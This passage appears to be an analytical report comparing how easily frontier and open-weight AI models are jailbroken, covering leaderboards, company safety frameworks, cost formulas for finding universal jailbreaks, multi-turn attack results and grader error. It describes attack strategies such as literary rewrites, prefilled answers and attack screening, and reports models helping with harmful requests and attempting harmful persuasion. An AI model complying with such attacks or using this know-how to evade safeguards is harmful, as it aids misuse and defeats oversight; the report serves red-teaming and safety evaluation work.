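- **Cybersecurity:** They trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text as the goal, in an environment where it could write and run code.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

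The method suits an open-weight release because it assumes that refusals will fail, but it does not make the model harder to misuse. gpt-oss passed because it was not capable enough to cross the threshold. A model as strong as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rates "High" in both subjects, would fail the same test even without malicious fine-tuning.

The result also depends on how well the developer simulates an attacker. Someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to better tools, and the developer can't recall a model whose weights are public. When developers compare a new model with those already public, each release may look acceptable because it adds only slightly to what is available, even as the total risk keeps growing.

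A developer can delay releasing a model's weights when a test suggests too much risk. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. A delay gives companies time to fix flaws in their software before attackers get a capable model they can run privately. UK AISI calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". In July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

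### A twelvefold range among open-weight models

Open-weight models differ a great deal in robustness, at least in how they respond to plain requests, as a December 2026 ranking by Arena shows. If public weights explained most of the differences in robustness between models, open-weight models should all be about equally weak. Arena is a company known for ranking models by users' blind votes. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the ranking's method and results.

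Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations with AI models. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which acted as agents in an isolated test environment with no internet connection. Other AI models then judged whether the open-weight models had really helped.

| Model | Developer | Share of attempts in which it helped |
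|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 8.4% |
| Average of all 15 models | | about 15% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 44.2% |

The model least resistant to jailbreaks helped about twelve times as often as the most resistant. All 15 models have public weights, so something else, such as their training, must explain the difference.

Repeating a request also made the models more likely to help at least once. On average, they helped with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If every try had been independent, a model that helps 44.2% of the time would have helped at least once on about 95% of requests. MiniMax's model therefore refused some requests quite consistently, but someone running it privately could try each one several times without penalty.

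A model's first move also strongly predicted whether it would help. When a model started by using a tool, it went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it wrote some text first. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. Developers might prevent many of these failures by training agents to assess a request before using any tools, though the models that write first may just be more cautious in general.

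Arena's ranking is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks because it used plain requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second, yet it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests in FAR.AI's test when the attackers wrote the opening of its answer. Arena's requests also didn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Better evidence comes from CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and from the test that rewrote harmful requests in literary styles, in which open-weight models also differed widely. The differences between open-weight models in all these tests matter less once an attacker is willing to alter the weights.

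### Closed models that break just as easily

Public weights can't explain the gap on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because all four models on it are closed-weight. Some closed models are no harder to jailbreak than open ones. In the test with literary styles, attacks succeeded about as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 as against the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and much more often than against Qwen 3.5 27B. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence, so Google and SpaceXAI could strengthen their hosted models with existing methods.

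## Company priorities as the explanation

Better training and filters can explain how a model resists jailbreaks, but not why only some companies have them. One answer is that robustness depends on a company's priorities: what it forbids, how much it spends on enforcement, and whether it will delay a launch until the protection works.

FAR.AI attributes the differences to company priorities, arguing in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "security today is a choice." Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards defines the attacks a frontier model should withstand and relies only on defences that developers already use. If every company could copy these defences, a company whose model can be jailbroken for $58 has presumably not made them a priority. FAR.AI also says that an unnamed leading developer recently delayed a launch to add stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

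Some of these priorities are public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a framework.

### Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before they were sure

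Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. Anthropic must apply stricter protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

Anthropic calls the stricter protections the AI Safety Level 3 Standard. They must hold up against sophisticated attackers other than governments, including people who try to steal the model's weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it decided to prepare them even though its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. It launched Claude Opus 4 with these protections in May 2025, although it hadn't determined that this model needed them.

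Anthropic's new measures against misuse applied only to requests for help with those four kinds of weapon, and targeted universal jailbreaks in particular. Anthropic did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone could look up. This choice fits Claude Opus 4.6's later results in the test with literary styles, where it resisted every request about these weapons but not every cyber request.

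Cybersecurity had become a much higher priority for Anthropic by the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It also accepted more over-refusal than in any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which had "real costs" for its relations with customers. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

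Anthropic's summary of those tests was more reassuring than UK AISI's. On 12 June, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But three days earlier, Xander Davies of UK AISI had announced "substantial progress" towards one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used software tools. Both statements can be true, because a jailbreak that sometimes works is not yet universal.

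OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the product as High, which activated its biological safeguards. ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

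OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5. It later treated even GPT-5.5 Instant, its fast, everyday model, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards to attack, along with the internal access described earlier.

### Google DeepMind's and SpaceXAI's looser rules

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, reviews the framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It credits Google with extending the framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of AI. But it recommends that Google make its thresholds measurable, and finds it unclear who at Google could stop a launch independently of its executives.

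Google's safeguards are far stronger for biology than for other dangerous subjects, as its block rates in FAR.AI's tests showed. A company's priorities can therefore differ greatly between subjects.

SpaceXAI was slower to set firm rules. In February 2025 the company, then called xAI, published a draft risk framework with placeholders for thresholds it planned to set in a later version. That July it released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The next version of the framework, the *xAI Risk Management Framework* (2025), outlined quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize".

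The current *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, is stricter. SpaceXAI must now judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it to the public. The company also commits to using refusal training, system messages and filters "as appropriate". But the sections on accepting and reducing risk set no maximum jailbreak rate, so a model that is easy to jailbreak would not automatically fail.

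SpaceXAI and Anthropic also treat doubtful requests differently. SpaceXAI trains Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 blocks cyber requests unless they look clearly safe. A rule based on clear intent is easier to evade, because many jailbreaks hide or excuse the purpose of a request. The few plain requests that Grok 4.5 answered in FAR.AI's tests also left the harmful purpose unstated. However, SpaceXAI does test Grok on requests with hidden intent, so its policy goes beyond this rule.

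SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and dated its system card, *Model Card* (2026), 14 July. In the card, SpaceXAI advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" and promises never to silently switch users to a weaker model. Anthropic switches Fable 5 users to a weaker model when a classifier blocks their request, but it notifies them.

A difference in ability doesn't explain why SpaceXAI protects its model less. SpaceXAI reports that without safeguards, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, scored 83.6%. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5%, while expert virologists working within their own specialities averaged 22.1%, according to SpaceXAI's 2025 draft. The company still describes Grok's knowledge of biology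 and chemistry as "sub-threshold", without giving the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, added protection without waiting for proof that their models had crossed a threshold.

SpaceXAI also relied on its own tests of Grok 4.5's safeguards. The card credits outside groups with some of the coding results but names none that tried to break the safeguards.

### SpaceXAI's jailbreak rate of 0.73%

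SpaceXAI reports that under jailbreak attacks, Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. The attacks included single messages and longer conversations, with the jailbreak in either the user's message or the system message. Yet FAR.AI found that 385 of its expert's 500 attacks were universal jailbreaks for the same model.

Part of the explanation is that SpaceXAI's figure is an average across attacks, while FAR.AI counts how many attacks work reliably. Suppose a company tries 1,000 attacks, and seven work on every request while the rest never work. The average success rate would be 0.7%, but an attacker who found any of the seven could get help with every request.

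Averaging can't account for the whole gap, however. An attack that is universal in one of FAR.AI's five domains works on at least 75% of a fifth of the requests, or 15% of the total. Since 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, their average success rate on Grok 4.5 must have been at least

77% × 15% ≈ 11.6%

This is about sixteen times SpaceXAI's figure. For FAR.AI's random attacks, of which 6.3% were universal, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.9%, which is much closer to SpaceXAI's result. SpaceXAI must therefore have used weaker attacks than the expert's, requests that Grok refuses more reliably, a better-protected version of the model, or a stricter definition of compliance.

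SpaceXAI's own results suggest that weak attacks are at least part of the reason. A jailbreak should make a model comply more often, but in SpaceXAI's tests Grok complied less often:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no jailbreak | Harmful requests answered, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.73% |

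The figures for the older model come from the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and cover jailbreaks in the user's message. The pattern may have arisen because SpaceXAI had trained Grok to recognise these attacks, so using one made a request look more suspicious. The comparison is less certain for Grok 4.5 because its two figures may come from different sets of requests.

SpaceXAI may have improved the attacks it tests with since then. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal set of jailbreak templates, each a single message. For Grok 4.5, the company describes a broader set that it updates with newly observed techniques. It doesn't say how many attacks the set contains or what the requests were about, so nobody outside the company can tell how hard the test was.

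The safeguards in use may also have differed. SpaceXAI had "the full suite of safeguards enabled" when it measured how often Grok 4.5 refuses weapons requests, but it says only that it "may" add some of its filters to the model. FAR.AI used the ordinary API, which blocked none of its plain cyber requests to Grok, so paying customers may get less protection than Grok had in SpaceXAI's own tests.

### Harmful persuasion without a jailbreak

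When a jailbreak succeeds, the developer may have tried to prevent it and failed, or may not have tried very hard. A test that uses no jailbreak can help distinguish these cases, because the model doesn't have to resist any trick. Kowal, Timm and colleagues ran such a test at FAR.AI for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026).

The researchers told each model to persuade a user of a statement. The user first gave their view, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to change it. Some statements were harmless, while others promoted acts such as mass murder, torture or child sexual abuse.

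Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost all of the harmful persuasion, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted less than 10%. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35%, so the company's newer and more capable model was much worse at refusing.

OpenAI and Anthropic had recently improved. In FAR.AI's first round of tests, in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics about a quarter of the time. Six months later, the two companies' newest models almost never did. A developer can therefore largely fix this problem if it decides to.

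Google knows how to train a model to refuse, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of FAR.AI's plain requests about weapons and hacking. The most likely explanation for the persuasion result is that Google put much less work into preventing harmful persuasion than into refusing direct requests for dangerous help.

Google seems more likely to have controlled such persuasion inconsistently than to have deliberately allowed it. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly but about 25% when it reasoned at length. If Google had meant to permit these requests, longer reasoning should not have made so much difference. The rate also rose and fell across successive Gemini releases with no overall trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro.

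The wording of the instructions also mattered somewhat. The main version described the exercise as research and urged the model to try as hard as it could, which might count as mild pressure. Without that wording, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted harmful persuasion 75% of the time.

Google had noticed a related problem itself. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Kowal and colleagues cite, Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models. It saw no evidence that the model was also better at manipulation, but Kowal and colleagues argue that the test had too few participants to tell.

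### What company safety ratings measure

Independent ratings offer a broader view of companies' priorities. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The final grades are averages on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

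The table compares some of these grades with the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's random search:

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | more than $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | about $278 |
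| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | about $58 |

The companies rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them differ. Google's overall grade is close to OpenAI's and far above SpaceXAI's, while Gemini's resistance to jailbreaks is much closer to Grok's. Google also got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI for risk assessment, which covers how thoroughly a company tests for dangerous abilities and how much it lets outsiders check its work. A company can evidently assess risks reasonably well without building safeguards that withstand attack.

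The index covers many subjects that have little to do with jailbreaks, such as protection for whistleblowers, military contracts and positions on regulation. It also depends on what companies disclose, and SpaceXAI did not answer the survey this time. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the launches of Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. The experts called SpaceXAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about releasing a model. SpaceXAI's new framework, which took effect four weeks later, at least requires a release decision.

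Robustness seems to depend more on specific work to prevent misuse than on a company's overall caution. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI built the strongest defences against jailbreaks that FAR.AI has measured.

### No legal minimum for robustness

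No law in force appears to require a specific level of robustness, such as a maximum attack success rate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce serious risks, but sets no passing score. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

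*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and says that legislators use the frameworks as a point of reference. A company's priorities can therefore influence how much the law requires of it. In June 2026, the United States had only proposals at the federal level, including an OpenAI plan that Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

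The US government has nevertheless acted against a company because of a jailbreak. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the model. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the model down for everyone.

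The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the basis was most likely a 2018 law on exports with both civilian and military uses. It also urges the government to explain publicly what the threat was and what companies must do about it.

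Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It still trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

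Outside pressure can therefore strengthen safeguards even without a legal minimum, so a model's robustness doesn't depend only on what its developer wants. But the government didn't pressure the developers of the least robust models. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreaks for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Circular reasoning and Google's resources

The priorities explanation can easily become circular. Someone who sees that Grok is easy to jailbreak may conclude that SpaceXAI doesn't care about safeguards, and then use that conclusion to explain why Grok is easy to jailbreak. To avoid this, evidence about a company's priorities has to come from somewhere other than its jailbreak results.

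Some earlier evidence is consistent with company priorities explaining part of the difference in jailbreak resistance. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger safeguards about a year before FAR.AI's tests, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4 without a system card in the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third and SpaceXAI fourth. FAR.AI's later results fit that order, with Claude and GPT tied for first place. A random ranking would have had a one in 12 chance of fitting the results, because two of the 24 possible orders do. This is modest evidence, and the index was not fully independent because it included some safety benchmarks.

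Google is harder to explain. It is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, and it is helping Anthropic draft the severity scale for jailbreaks, so it has both money and access to expertise. Resources alone therefore can't explain the differences in robustness. Google also has a detailed framework and a respectable rating, which counts against any simple link between a company's stated commitments and its robustness.

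Google's stronger protection in biology could reconcile these facts. Google might have got similar results in the other domains if it had put the same effort into them. The same reasoning applies to SpaceXAI, which also protected biology best.

A company's priorities can affect robustness only through things like training, filters and testing, so this explanation complements the technical explanations. Spending figures would be a more direct test of it, but companies publish few that outsiders can compare. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had doubled the team working on Fable 5's safeguards, but did not disclose the team's size.

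## Measurement as part of the explanation

Part of the hundredfold gap between models comes from how testers measure it. FAR.AI alone has published three prices for a universal cybersecurity jailbreak of Grok 4.5, all based on the same harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, while the full report by Timm and colleagues gives $206 for one kind of attacker and $954 for another.

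The $24, like the $58 average for all domains, is FAR.AI's spending per universal jailbreak found. The other two figures estimate what an attacker would pay to find a single one and confirm that it works reliably. The estimate is $206 if the attacker first screens out weak attacks with a few cheap queries, and $954 if every attack gets the full test.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost of a jailbreak

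The attacker who screens tries each attack on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Each survivor goes on to face 103 requests in total and has to succeed on 75% of them. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is the smallest number that can usually distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

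- *c* is the average price of one query.
- *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the screen. Every attack costs 8 queries, and each one that passes costs another 95.
- *N* is the number of attacks in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both stages. *N / W* is therefore how many attacks the attacker works through, on average, before one succeeds.
- *R* raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-duplicates that share most of their building blocks. Timm and colleagues treat ten variations on one trick as little more than one way in. If all the attacks are distinct, *R* is 1.

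Suppose a query costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the screen, 10 attacks in a pool of 1,000 are universal, and *R* is 2. The attacker spends about 88 cents per attack on the equivalent of 200 attacks, for a total of $175. Without the screen, every attack would need 103 queries and the total would be $1,030.

The formula makes the 75% threshold very sharp. An attack that works on 85% of requests passes the 103-request test more than 99% of the time, while one that works on 65% passes about 1% of the time. The formula also increases this contrast by giving no credit to attacks that work half the time or less.

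If no attack succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets *W* to 3, following a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. FAR.AI used this substitution to get its figure of "more than $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

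### From 21-fold to 245-fold

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attacks. That rate of 6.3% is at least 21 times the comparison rate, which is below 0.3%. The gap in dollars is larger, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58. The remaining factor of about 12 comes from the cost of testing each attack.

FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on random attacks against Grok, or $3.65 per attack. The $14,200 bound covers about 333 attacks, which works out at roughly $42.50 each. Two things could account for the difference:

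- **More queries per attack.** The bound seems to assume the full 103 queries for every attack. FAR.AI's actual search of Grok used at least 40 per attack, because it screened each one on 8 requests in five domains. This explains a factor of 2.6 at most.
- **A higher price per query.** At 103 queries per attack, the bound implies about 41 cents per query. Grok's queries cost 9 cents at most. This explains a factor of at least 4.5.

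Timm and colleagues don't state the query price behind the bound, so this split is a reconstruction. But the price probably isn't specific to Claude or GPT. The companies set their own prices, yet the bound for biology is also $14,200 on Grok and Gemini, where random search found nothing either. At Grok's price, the same search would cost at most about $3,100.

The treatment of screening matters even more when FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding just one jailbreak. Screening makes Grok about five to seven times cheaper to break, but leaves the bound for Claude and GPT at $14,200:

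| Attacker | Grok 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens attacks first | $102 to $206 | more than $14,200 | 69 to 139 |
| Gives every attack the full test | $719 to $954 | more than $14,200 | 15 to 20 |

The ranges cover the four domains other than biology. The second row is the fairer comparison because the attacker follows the same procedure against every model. With that procedure, the bound is only about two to seven times the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro.

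Screening would also help an attacker searching for a jailbreak of Claude. If screening ruled out nearly every attack after 8 queries instead of 103, the search behind the $14,200 bound would cost about $1,100, roughly five to eleven times what the screening attacker pays for Grok.

### A minimum set by the size of the test

The figures for Claude and GPT are lower bounds, so Grok could be far more than 15 or 21 times easier to jailbreak than Claude. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks on Claude and still found nothing, the minimum gap in success rates would have risen from 21-fold to 210-fold, even though neither model had changed.

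The attacks chosen by FAR.AI's expert give a much higher minimum for the gap and don't depend on prices. On Grok, 385 of the 500 were universal. None were universal on Claude or GPT, which by the rule of three suggests a true rate below 0.6% and a gap of at least 128-fold. For Gemini, with 231 universal jailbreaks, the gap is at least 77-fold. The rule of three is less reliable here because one person wrote all 500 attacks and reused many of the same ingredients. Still, the expert's attacks support "a hundredfold" better than the dollar figures do.

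### What repeated tries do to a success rate

Success rates per attempt make the differences look much smaller. In Gray Swan's biological tests, one attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten tries, the chances are about 25% and 47%. The same two rates can produce almost any ratio, depending on what the attacker needs:

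| What the attacker needs | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in one try | 2.9% | 6.2% | 2.1 |
| One success in ten tries | 25% | 47% | 1.9 |
| One success in 100 tries | 95% | 99.8% | 1.05 |
| Success at all five steps of a task, with ten tries at each | 0.1% | 2.4% | 22 |

An attacker who wants one answer and can keep trying will find the models almost equally easy to break. But for a task with several steps, a twofold difference between models at each step multiplies into a large one. A universal jailbreak would let the attacker avoid this multiplication, because the same attack would work at most steps.

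Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations.

### Cisco's rankings for single messages and conversations

Testing models with conversations instead of single messages can reverse their order of resistance to jailbreaks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI. It used the same 2,006 single-message attacks on each model, plus a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the responses. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

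| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 33–34% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Grok and Nova 2 Lite were about equally vulnerable to single-message attacks, but against multi-turn attacks Grok was the weakest of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite was the strongest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical results in the single-message test, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

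The single-turn and multi-turn tests used separate sets of attacks, so conversation length may not be the only cause of the difference in results. Conley and Chang present their results as a comparison of models, not proof of what makes them fail. The multi-turn sample was also fairly small, at about 97 conversations per model.

Cisco sells AI security products, which gives it an interest in finding that models are unsafe on their own. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model and mentions its own product, AI Defense. This interest is more likely to have affected the overall success rates than the ranking, since Cisco ran all the models through the same test.

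The study is also a poor guide to weapons safeguards, because models most often failed to refuse single messages involving hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Resistance to jailbreaks can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. Davies reported in December 2025 that UK AISI's experts took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

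### Fixed attacks may flatter the strongest models

FAR.AI relied on static attacks, which probably makes the gap between models look wider than it would be for a skilled attacker, because adaptive methods help most against the best-defended models. An adaptive attacker has little to gain on Grok, which the expert's fixed attacks already broke 77% of the time. On Claude or GPT, even one success would replace the lower bound of $14,200 with an actual cost.

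The static test was still harder than one that reused well-known prompts. FAR.AI expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so it took the underlying ideas and wrote new versions. Claude and GPT therefore did more than recognise old text. But a determined attacker would tailor the attacks to a specific model, which FAR.AI didn't do.

Static tests may also partly measure general capability. Conley and Chang cite an analysis of safety benchmarks which found that scores for resisting static attacks correlate closely with a model's general capability, while scores for resisting adaptive attacks correlate with it much less. Davies' results from expert attackers fit this pattern, because capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance.

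### The jailbreaks that FAR.AI's graders missed

FAR.AI's graders, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other responses as jailbreaks.

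These errors make the counts of universal jailbreaks conservative. If the graders missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to qualify. But the miss rate must vary between attacks, because many qualified in the explosives domain, where the graders missed 27% of real jailbreaks. If they had missed 27% of every attack's successes there, no attack could have scored above 73%. The 23.6% also doesn't apply directly to any single attack, because FAR.AI chose its sample from Grok and Gemini to contain equal numbers of apparent successes and failures.

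Grader error is unlikely to explain the models' ranking. The graders missed 24.7% of the real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, so the errors gave neither model much advantage over the other.

The result for GPT is a little less certain. In the first round of labelling, people marked five of 100 responses from GPT-5.5 as jailbroken, while the graders flagged none of those five. FAR.AI then had reviewers recheck every response on which people and graders disagreed, without showing them either verdict, and they decided that none of the five was a real jailbreak. Because this review covered only disagreements, it could bring the labels closer to the graders' verdicts but couldn't uncover mistakes that both had made. The labellers were FAR.AI's own red-teamers and were not experts in weapons. Even so, an attack that worked on most requests to GPT or Claude would have been hard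 for the graders to miss.

### Testing through the developer interface

FAR.AI sent its attacks through each company's API, the interface for software developers. A consumer app such as ChatGPT may have extra filters and instructions from the company, so the same model could be harder to jailbreak there. An API can also give an attacker more control, for example by letting them write the system message.

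The cost formula leaves out the risk of losing an account. The search behind the $14,200 bound would involve about 34,000 queries about weapons or hacking. A company that reviews suspicious accounts would probably notice, and the attacker would then have to buy new ones. FAR.AI's figures may therefore understate the cost of jailbreaking such a company's models.

Conley and Chang's rates may be too high for a similar reason. They say they tested base models, not finished products, which can add system messages and content filters. The safety index from Artificial Analysis measures safety differently, combining four public tests with one of the company's own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index also rewards harmless answers, so a model that blocked everything would not get a perfect score on it, though it would on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

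### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". If this effect were large, it might distort comparisons between models. For example, if the few successful attacks on a well-defended model produced worse answers, the gap between models in useful help would be wider than the gap in attack success rates.

Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears in more capable models. Compliance is therefore a better indicator of real help in the newest models than in older ones.

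Some of FAR.AI's 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok may still produce confident but wrong answers. Timm and colleagues argue that the difference in jailbreak counts is too large for this to change the ranking. That is reasonable for Grok and Claude, since most of the 385 would have to be useless for the two models to have similar counts.

### A shared scale for severity

A count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that yields little more than a textbook would and one that helps someone break into a hospital's network. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a scale that would grade a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the scale to CVSS, the standard system for scoring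 how serious a software flaw is. The criteria overlap with those in an earlier draft by Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software.

Researchers and companies currently have no agreed way to settle disputes about a jailbreak's severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest how serious the jailbreaks are and decide for themselves when to fix them. They also say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A tally of reported jailbreaks could therefore make the best-defended models look the most vulnerable.

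A severity scale could widen or narrow the gap. Grok's many jailbreaks would count for less if most unlocked only information that is easy to find elsewhere. A single severe jailbreak for Claude could count for more than dozens of minor ones for Grok.

### The part of the gap that survives

Google's and OpenAI's models show how much the ratio depends on the yardstick, because several tests cover both companies:

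| Yardstick | Google | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, requests rewritten in literary styles | 73.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30.2% (GPT-5.4) | 2.4 |
| Success rate, Cisco's multi-turn attacks | 73.35% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 24.68% (GPT-5.4) | 3.0 |
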